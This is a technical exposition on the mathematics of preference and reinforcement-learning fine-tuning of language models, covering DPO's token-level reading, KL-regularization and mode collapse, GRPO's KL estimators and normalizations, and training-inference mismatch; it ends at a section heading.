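In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive DPO's loss from token rewards. They assume that people compare responses by the sum of these rewards, then replace each sum with the policy's total log-ratio plus the value of the prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, so its value cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did.

Training does not change, but each token's log-ratio can now be interpreted as a scaled advantage, because $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$ at the optimum. If the reward includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in their paper, then the network's logits multiplied by $\beta$ are Q-values, up to a constant for each state.

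This reading requires that transitions are deterministic, that the compared responses share a prompt and run to the end, and that choices between them follow the Bradley-Terry model based on summed reward. Like any reading of rewards from log-ratios, it also requires that the policy is optimal.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to a shift of the form $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem is less powerful than it may sound, because each state in a text has exactly one history, so any two ways of dividing the same total reward among the tokens differ by such a shift. Comparisons of complete responses therefore cannot show which tokens earned the reward, and DPO doesn't require this information.

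To see whether the advantages are sensible in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. In one summary about negotiating a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at these two errors. They present this as a qualitative result that needs larger tests.

The theory also predicts that searching for high-reward text is the same as searching for likely text under the optimal policy. Beam search, which extends several promising partial responses at once, raised win rates against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent with five beams. With more beams, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect reward. Beam search can also help models without preference training, so the gain alone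 is weak evidence for the Q-function reading.

### Token scores as process rewards

A process reward scores the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. Human step labels are expensive, so a DPO policy's token log-ratios are sometimes used as step scores instead. Until the policy is optimal, those scores can be wrong even if the ranking of complete responses is right.

A half-trained policy for the two-token example might pick the shared first token with probability 0.45 and then B with probability 0.99. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are then 0.10, 0.40 and −3.79, so the ranking is correct. But the first step towards B scores $\log(0.45/0.5)\approx-0.11$, while its true advantage is 0.247. A search that discards partial responses with negative scores would therefore never reach B, the best response. Scoring the step correctly requires the soft value of the partial response,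 which averages over every continuation, including those that no annotator compared.

Misplaced credit does less damage in reinforcement learning. Without discounting, the expected policy gradient depends only on each response's total reward, so moving reward between tokens within a response changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. Errors in the total do change the expected value, and implicit rewards often have such errors on unfamiliar wording, as Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test showed.

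Zero is not a neutral token score either. In any state, the average score is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\ \text{for tokens from the reference},\qquad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{for tokens from the policy}.$$

Adding up scores therefore tends to penalize longer responses from the reference and favour longer ones from the policy, regardless of quality. Rafailov and colleagues use the average log-ratio over the reference's responses to explain why preferred responses often lose probability in DPO. If a developer first fine-tunes the reference on the preferred responses, the average log-ratio of those responses has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. It did fall in their experiment, but without this fine-tuning the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

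### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

All of these derivations assume that people add up rewards and then choose with logistic (Boltzmann) noise. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge regret, which is how far a series of choices falls short of the best available. Under this model, the probability of preferring one series to another is the logistic function of the difference between their summed advantages. Someone who judges by regret prefers the safe action to the lottery 73 percent of the time, whether or not the lottery paid off.

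For two complete text responses to the same prompt, each response's summed advantage is its total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for both. The two models of judgment therefore predict identical choices, and no amount of ordinary preference data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ for unfinished responses, for pairs with different prompts, and when chance affects the outcome.

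Contrastive preference learning uses the regret model but replaces the advantage with a log-probability, or with a log-ratio if there is a reference. No normalizer has to cancel, so the two sequences can start from different states, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the method is not limited to deterministic text. In the lottery example, it gives the correct 0.27. However, judges need to know more under the regret model. For example, a person who rates part of a long proof has to know whether the approach could still have worked.

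If a developer fits a summed-reward model to the preferences of people who judge by regret, the developer learns an advantage function and mistakes it for a reward function. The mistake is harmless at first, because using the advantage function as a reward preserves the optimal policy. But advantages depend on what can happen next, so they can become wrong when the developer gives the agent new tools.

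*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies more generally which errors in a behaviour model are harmless. If people's choices are noisy in an unexpected way but the best action is still the most common one, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann noise can still infer which actions are optimal. A wrong discount factor is much worse, because an analyst who assumes a factor of 0.99 cannot distinguish a reward from the same reward plus $0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If the true factor is 1, this addition contains an uncancelled $-0.01\,\Phi(s')$, and since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the inferred reward can favour almost any behaviour. RLHF on text usually has no discount, so the danger is greater in robotics and other long-running tasks.

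### Entropy bonuses with 100,000 tokens

Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, $\beta H(\pi)$, to keep a policy from becoming too predictable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity that connects it to the KL penalty:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\right].$$

The second term discourages tokens that are unlikely under the reference. An entropy bonus leaves it out, which amounts to using a uniform reference.

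This works for a robot with ten possible actions, but most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at a given point. Suppose 10 tokens out of 100,000 are sensible and have $Q=1$, while the others have $Q=0$. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy picks a nonsensical token 31 percent of the time. The gap in $Q$ is usually smaller than 1, because a model can often recover from one stray token. With a gap of 0.3, the optimal policy puts only 4 percent of its probability on sensible tokens, even at $\beta=0.05$.

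Lowering $\beta$ further suppresses the nonsense but also removes the variety that the bonus was meant to protect. To keep nonsense to one token in 10,000 with a gap of 0.3, $\beta$ has to be about 0.016. At that setting, a difference of 0.05 in reward between two good options makes one of them 22 times as likely as the other. A KL penalty keeps nonsense rare because the reference already gives nonsensical tokens little probability, but it does not prevent the loss of variety.

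### An optimum without variety

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues ask how varied a policy would be if training worked perfectly. The answer follows from the earlier formula, in which the optimum's log-odds between two responses equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$ the one with the higher reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two responses have equal rewards, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem might, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference for any $\beta$.

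*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that KL regularization prevents collapse because every response keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities are nonzero, but a response with probability $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

Switching to the forward KL, which has a reputation for covering all the good options, doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

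$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda-r(x,y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add to one. The concentration is milder. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$, B gets 94 percent, compared with 99.99 percent under the reverse KL. But responses with equal rewards again keep their ratio from the reference.

Their repair, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. It picks the good response $z$ that is likeliest under the reference and gives every other good response the reward

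$$r(x,z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

All good responses are then equally likely at the optimum. The adjustment can be small. If one answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy and $\beta=0.01$, the rarer answer's reward increases by only 0.027.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. The formula does not fully explain the ordinary runs, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's proportions of 1 and 2. The runs that settled on 2, the rarer answer, must have done so through sampling noise or some other feature of training.

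A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative ones. The outside reward comes from a model not used in training, and the last column estimates how many functionally different answers Qwen3-1.7B gives.

| Method | Outside reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a REINFORCE variant | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
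| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for distinct answers, so only the forward version clearly improves on the baselines. Neither version restored the base model's semantic diversity. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but the number of structurally different groups stayed about the same or fell.

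MARA's optimum also makes every good string equally likely, and most strings that contain a correct answer are long and rambling. Training stops far short of that optimum, which probably helps. A reward model's mistakes do more harm too, because a rare bad response that it scores highly gets the same boost as a rare good one.

### Collapse during training

Some losses of variety cannot come from the optimum. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that RLVR often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate, and the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward, the Gibbs policy, raises the success rate on every problem. So pass@k can fall only if training makes the model worse at some problems. If success rates of 0.5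 and 0.05 on two problems become 0.9 and 0, average accuracy rises from 0.28 to 0.45, but average pass@16 drops from 0.78 to 0.5.

Li and colleagues propose replacing the reverse KL with other divergences, which may help a model retain skills during training. The change cannot make correct answers equally likely at the optimum, because a penalty that depends only on each response's probability ratio gives responses with equal rewards the same ratio.

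*Anchored Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes how even penalizing errors can narrow a policy during training. Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the third is wrong. A policy-gradient step that penalizes the third response raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the first goes from 6 times as likely as the second to almost 10 times as likely, although the step contained no evidence that the first was better.

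Repeated updates have a similar effect on small differences in reward, which add up over the rounds of policy mirror descent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the expected-return objective itself and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability $p_\pi(o)$. Taken literally, this changes nothing to optimize, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_\pi}\left[\frac{r(o)}{p_\pi(o)}\right]=\sum_o r(o)$$

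is the same for every policy that can reach all outcomes. It works if training treats the scaled reward as a constant when computing the gradient. The update then follows $\sum_o r(o)\,\nabla\log p_\pi(o)$, which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two equally good outcomes become equally likely even if one started out rare. A KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the reference, without also having to prevent collapse.

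Counting outcomes instead of strings avoids rewarding many wordings of the same answer, but requires a way to tell which responses share an outcome, which is much harder for a poem than for a final number. For open-ended writing, *Forty Shades of Blue* instead trains a single policy with numbered mode tokens, each of which prompts a different style of response, and optimizes quality and diversity together.

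## What GRPO's penalty and scaling optimize

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, after dividing each response's contribution by its length. GRPO also adds an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference to the loss. The result looks like a policy gradient for the KL-regularized objective $J$. But the penalty's gradient belongs to a different divergence, and the two divisions change how much each prompt and each response counts.

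### An unbiased value with the wrong gradient

Suppose a program scores each sampled response 1 if it is B and 0 otherwise. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the probability of B. But each score is a constant, so differentiating it with respect to the network's parameters gives zero, even though the probability of B depends on them.

In general, let $k_\theta(y)$ be any quantity computed from a sampled response. The gradient of its average has two parts:

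$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k_\theta(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

The first part measures how $k$ changes for a given response, and the second measures how changes to the policy affect which responses appear. A developer who puts $k$ in the loss gets only the first part, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second part, because training treats rewards as constants.

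Three common estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, they are

$$\text{K1}=-\log u,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad \text{K3}=u-1-\log u.$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the divergence. K3 adds $u-1$ to K1. This term averages zero under the policy, so K3 is also unbiased. GRPO uses K3 because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2 is biased, but its bias is small when the two policies are similar.

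The table shows all three when the policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The true divergence is 0.223, and its gradient with respect to the first response's log-odds is 0.347.

| Estimate | First response | Second response | Average | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.916 | −0.470 | 0.223 | 0.347 | 0 |
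| K2 | 0.420 | 0.110 | 0.265 | 0.077 | 0.347 |
| K3 | 0.316 | 0.130 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.300 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the last column. The gradient of K1 is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages zero, so K1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty. The gradient of K2 is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which has the correct average even though the value of K2 is biased. For K3,

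$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, whereas $J$ contains the reverse KL. Tang and Munos call the substitution incidental. The term $u-1$ was added only to reduce noise, but it determines the strength of the penalty, because multiplying it by any number $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the gradient by $\lambda$.

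K1 works in the reward because the part of its gradient that goes missing is zero. K3 does not. In the reward, its expected gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences almost cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. Farther away, the second divergence can grow without limit, and training can lower the "penalty" indefinitely by making some response rarer and rarer. This happens because K3 is large for a response that has become much less likely than under the reference, so subtracting K3 from the reward makes that response less likely still.

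### Where GRPO's penalty leads

If two one-token answers have rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.2, then at $\beta=0.1$ the Gibbs policy gives it a probability of 0.9998 (odds of $0.25\,e^{10}\approx 5{,}507$ to 1).

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policies at which GRPO stops changing. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation and assume large groups, their condition is

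$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)/\beta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's own average reward. This is the forward-KL optimum from the previous section, with $\Lambda=\beta+\bar r$. For the two answers it reduces to $p^2-0.9p-0.02=0$, so the better answer gets a probability of 0.922. The worse one keeps 7.8 percent, about 430 times as much as intended.

| β | Intended probability of the better answer | With K3 in the loss |
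|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2165 | 0.2170 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.992 |

At $\beta=1$, K3 moves the policy further than intended, so it is not always the more cautious choice. At $\beta=10$, the policy stays so close to the reference that the two divergences are nearly the same.

Vojnovic and Yun call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ the reverse KL because it reverses the arguments of the intended penalty. Tang and Munos also use this name, but forward KL is more common.

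Tang and Munos saw both regimes in language models. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta=0.001$. K3 in the loss and a correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against divergence from the reference, which they attributed to the small divergence. They then used the penalty alone to train the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 made little progress.

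### One token at a time

GRPO computes K3 separately for each token, which adds another gap between the penalty and $J$. The divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes sampled from the policy. Changing an early token's probability therefore changes the later divergences by changing which prefixes are sampled, and a per-token penalty leaves out this effect.

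For example, suppose a response can start with X or Y. After X, the policy continues exactly as the reference would, but after Y, its continuation has a divergence of 2 from the reference's. With $\beta=0.1$, the correct gradient subtracts an extra 0.2 from the reward for choosing Y. A token-level loss leaves this out, even if it uses K2, whose gradient is correct for each token by itself.

K3's token-level gradient is the gradient of the forward KL between next-token distributions, but the prefixes are sampled from the policy rather than the reference, so it is not the gradient of the forward KL between whole responses.

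K3 can also become extremely large when applied to whole responses. If a response's log-ratio is −20, K2 is 200, but K3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) reports this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In its Sudoku experiment, learning stagnated with K3 in the loss and collapsed with K1. With K2, training was steady and reached the highest reward.

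### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, always with samples from the current policy, and varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They subtracted a baseline from the reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so only the penalty differed between runs.

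| Estimate | Placement | Expected effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The one in $J$ | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 | Loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

The stable runs with K1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the zero gradient implies. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise destabilized the unstable runs.

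Training can still be stable when K3 is used in the loss, even though its gradient is biased. In expectation, the gradient at each prefix pulls the next-token distribution back towards the reference, and the pull gets stronger as the policy moves away. This is enough to prevent runaway drift, although the penalty balances the reward at a different point from the one $J$ specifies.

Putting K1 in the reward gave better final models than putting K3 in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6.21 percent on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94 percent on mathematics and 3.65 percent on the science questions. Adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. In a shorter Qwen run, this also did better than K3 in the loss alone, whether the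 estimate was K1 or K3.

It is less clear that the correct gradient caused these gains. The strength of the penalty at the same $\beta$ can differ between two divergences. In the two-answer example, K3 in the loss reaches 0.9998 only if $\beta$ falls from 0.1 to about 0.0002. Lower $\beta$ worked better for both methods in the experiment, so K3 might have caught up at a value below 0.05. Comparing whole curves of reward against divergence, as Tang and Munos did, avoids this problem. Shah and colleagues also measured the models' entropy and forward KL from the reference, and neither explained the difference in performance.

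### DeepSeek's correction

In the report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek (2025) changed the penalty. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that generated the responses, and let $u_t$ be the ratio $u$ for token $t$ given the tokens before it. The new penalty multiplies K3 by the token's importance ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\,\big(u_t-1-\log u_t\big).$$

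For any $\theta$, averaging this over tokens from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives exactly the reverse KL between the next-token distributions. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, differentiating inside the average is now legitimate. Writing $w_t$ for the importance ratio, the gradient for a sampled token is

$$w_t\big[(u_t-1-\log u_t)+(1-u_t)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=-w_t\log u_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

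The first term in the brackets comes from differentiating the ratio, so the correction matters even when $\pi_{\text{old}}=\pi_\theta$ and every ratio equals 1. Treating the ratio as a constant would drop this term. With the term included, the gradient is $w_t$ times the gradient of K2.

DeepSeek's main reason for the change was stability. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, uncorrected K3 multiplies that token's gradient by $1-500=-499$, while the corrected version multiplies it by $\log 0.002\approx-6.2$. DeepSeek reports that the large, unbounded weights produced noisy updates that gradually degraded the model's responses.

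The corrected penalty is unbiased for the token-level KL at a given prefix, but not for the sequence-level KL in $J$. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that importance weights correct for which policy produced a token but don't account for that token's effect on later tokens. Weighting by the ratio for the whole response would address this, but that ratio varies enormously for long responses.

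Vojnovic and Yun had already shown that this weighting, together with advantages that only subtract the mean, recovers the RLHF optimum when each response is a single choice. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) had also pointed out that GRPO's penalty lacked the importance weight. The training library verl has an option that reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise in a different way, by averaging over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token, and its estimator remains unbiased for the gradient.

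### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean reward changes the expected policy gradient by at most a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the update for one prompt as

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

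where $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Weight with division | Weight without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

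A prompt that the model solves half the time has the largest weight in both columns. The division raises the weight of hard and easy prompts relative to that one. For example, it raises the weight of a group with one correct response from 44 to 66 percent of the weight of an evenly split group.

If groups are large and the success rate is $p$, the expected gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

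GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average success rate $p$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent increases this objective about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. An update that raised one prompt from 1 to 2 percent and lowered another from 50 to 47 percent would improve GRPO's objective but reduce average accuracy. Raising an easy prompt from 98 to 99 percent increases the objective as much as raising a hard one from 1 to 2 percent.

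Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by length.

Whether the extra weight does harm depends on what a developer wants. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But the simulation adjusted each prompt's success rate independently, so it did not capture how progress on one prompt can make a language model worse at another.

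They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The division raised the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. With groups of eight, 44 percent of groups would be all correct or all wrong and contribute nothing. Larger groups make this less likely, but a prompt with a 5 percent success rate needs 69 responses to get 95 percent of the large-group gradient, compared with 11 for a prompt with a 50 percent rate.

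Vojnovic and Yun show that the division also amounts to replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$ in the KL penalty, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. As the policy settles on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens. In the two-answer example, this raises the better answer's probability from 0.922 to 0.994 at $\beta=0.1$, closer to the intended 0.9998, but at $\beta=1$ it raises the probability from 0.447 to 0.670, further from the intended 0.405.

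These results do not depend on the size of the reward gap. If a reward model scored the two answers 0.501 and 0.500, GRPO would prefer the first just as strongly as if the scores were 1 and 0. With the 0.501 and 0.500 scores, the Gibbs policy at $\beta=0.1$ would barely differ from the reference.

### A penalty in the reward and a standard deviation

Shah and colleagues recommend putting K1 in the reward, but Yao and colleagues found that GRPO with a KL penalty in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. The two results are compatible because only Yao and colleagues divided by the standard deviation after subtracting the penalty.

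If all eight responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up to the size of a normal advantage. Even $\beta=0.0001$ would give the same advantages as $\beta=1$. Groups like this are common, which may explain the collapse. Yao and colleagues argue more broadly that $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is not linear in the reward, so subtracting the penalty before scaling changes the objective.

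Their method, FRPO, computes the advantage from the original rewards, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios for the current token and all later ones. This accounts for the current token's effect on later penalties, which a token-level loss leaves out. The table gives their results as the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

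| Model | No penalty | K3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO's large advantage on the biggest model did not appear on the 4-billion-parameter one, where the ordinary penalty did slightly better.

### Dividing by length

GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. In the policy gradient, a response's advantage multiplies the sum of its token gradients, so this has the same effect as dividing the advantage by the response's length. If the advantages are ±1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has an effective advantage of −0.01, and one of 1,000 tokens has −0.001. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers, because they are penalized less, and shorter correct answers, because they are rewarded more.

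With the division by response length, subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward adds $-b/|y|$ to each response's score. This term varies with length, so its contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero, and the baseline biases the gradient.

Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for part of the growth in response length during training, which developers had often read as a sign that models were learning to reason. In their comparison, incorrect responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, and models trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned about as well with fewer tokens. They also found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO, although it is not part of PPO's objective. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division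 changes only the scale.

Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, we can't tell from that comparison which one made responses longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests division by the standard deviation alone, in models that combine given numbers to reach a target. The division made advantages up to 20 times larger. Responses grew longer, and the reward stalled after starting out similar to the reward in the run without the division. Training on only the positive advantages produced response lengths like those in the run without the division, while training on only the negative ones produced lengths like those in the run with it. So amplified penalties for wrong answers can also lengthen responses.

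Developers have adopted only some of these repairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that do not divide by response length. The version of GRPO in DeepSeek's V3.2 report subtracts only the mean reward but still divides by response length. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which controls the scale without favouring any response in the batch.

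### Training without the penalty

Many developers avoid choosing an estimator by setting $\beta$ to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual reason for the penalty, a reward model's inaccuracy on unfamiliar text, does not apply when a program checks the answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) omits the penalty from its main method because complex reasoning often requires moving far from the initial model. DeepSeek varies the penalty's strength by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss.

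The experimental evidence on whether the penalty helps is mixed. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and it did best without a penalty. They also found that a penalty could stabilize training when the responses came from a much older version of the policy. Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary penalty raised one model's score by 9 points and lowered another's by 3.

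## Training on samples from a different policy

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the policy being trained. In practice, one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the weights may change between the two steps. The responses then come from a slightly different policy, even in runs that developers call on-policy.

### Where the mismatch comes from

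Developers generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM, a program that produces text quickly, and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes store them at different precision. The order matters because computers round after each addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

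Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, compared the log-probabilities that the training and inference programs gave to the same tokens. The average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1, meaning one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

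Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They have larger errors because rounding can change which experts process a token. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in an ordinary model's outputs clustered near zero, while a mixture-of-experts model also had a long tail of large errors.

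Samples can also be stale, meaning an older version of the weights produced them. This happens whenever training makes several updates on one batch, as PPO does. Asynchronous systems add to this staleness by generating samples while training updates the model. If a response takes hours to generate, several versions of the model may each have written part of it.

Let $\mu$ be the sampler, with probabilities as the inference engine computes them. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that the training software computes from the sampler's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the one it computes from the current weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, factor the importance ratio of token $t$ into the two sources. Leaving out the preceding text, which is the same everywhere,

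$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

This ratio makes sense only if both programs work on the same tokens. If a system stores a response as text and converts it back to tokens, the conversion may split a word differently, and training then changes the probabilities of tokens that the model never sampled. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) notes that the usual ratio correction does not directly apply here. Passing the original token IDs to the training software avoids the problem.

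### A constant reward that changes the policy

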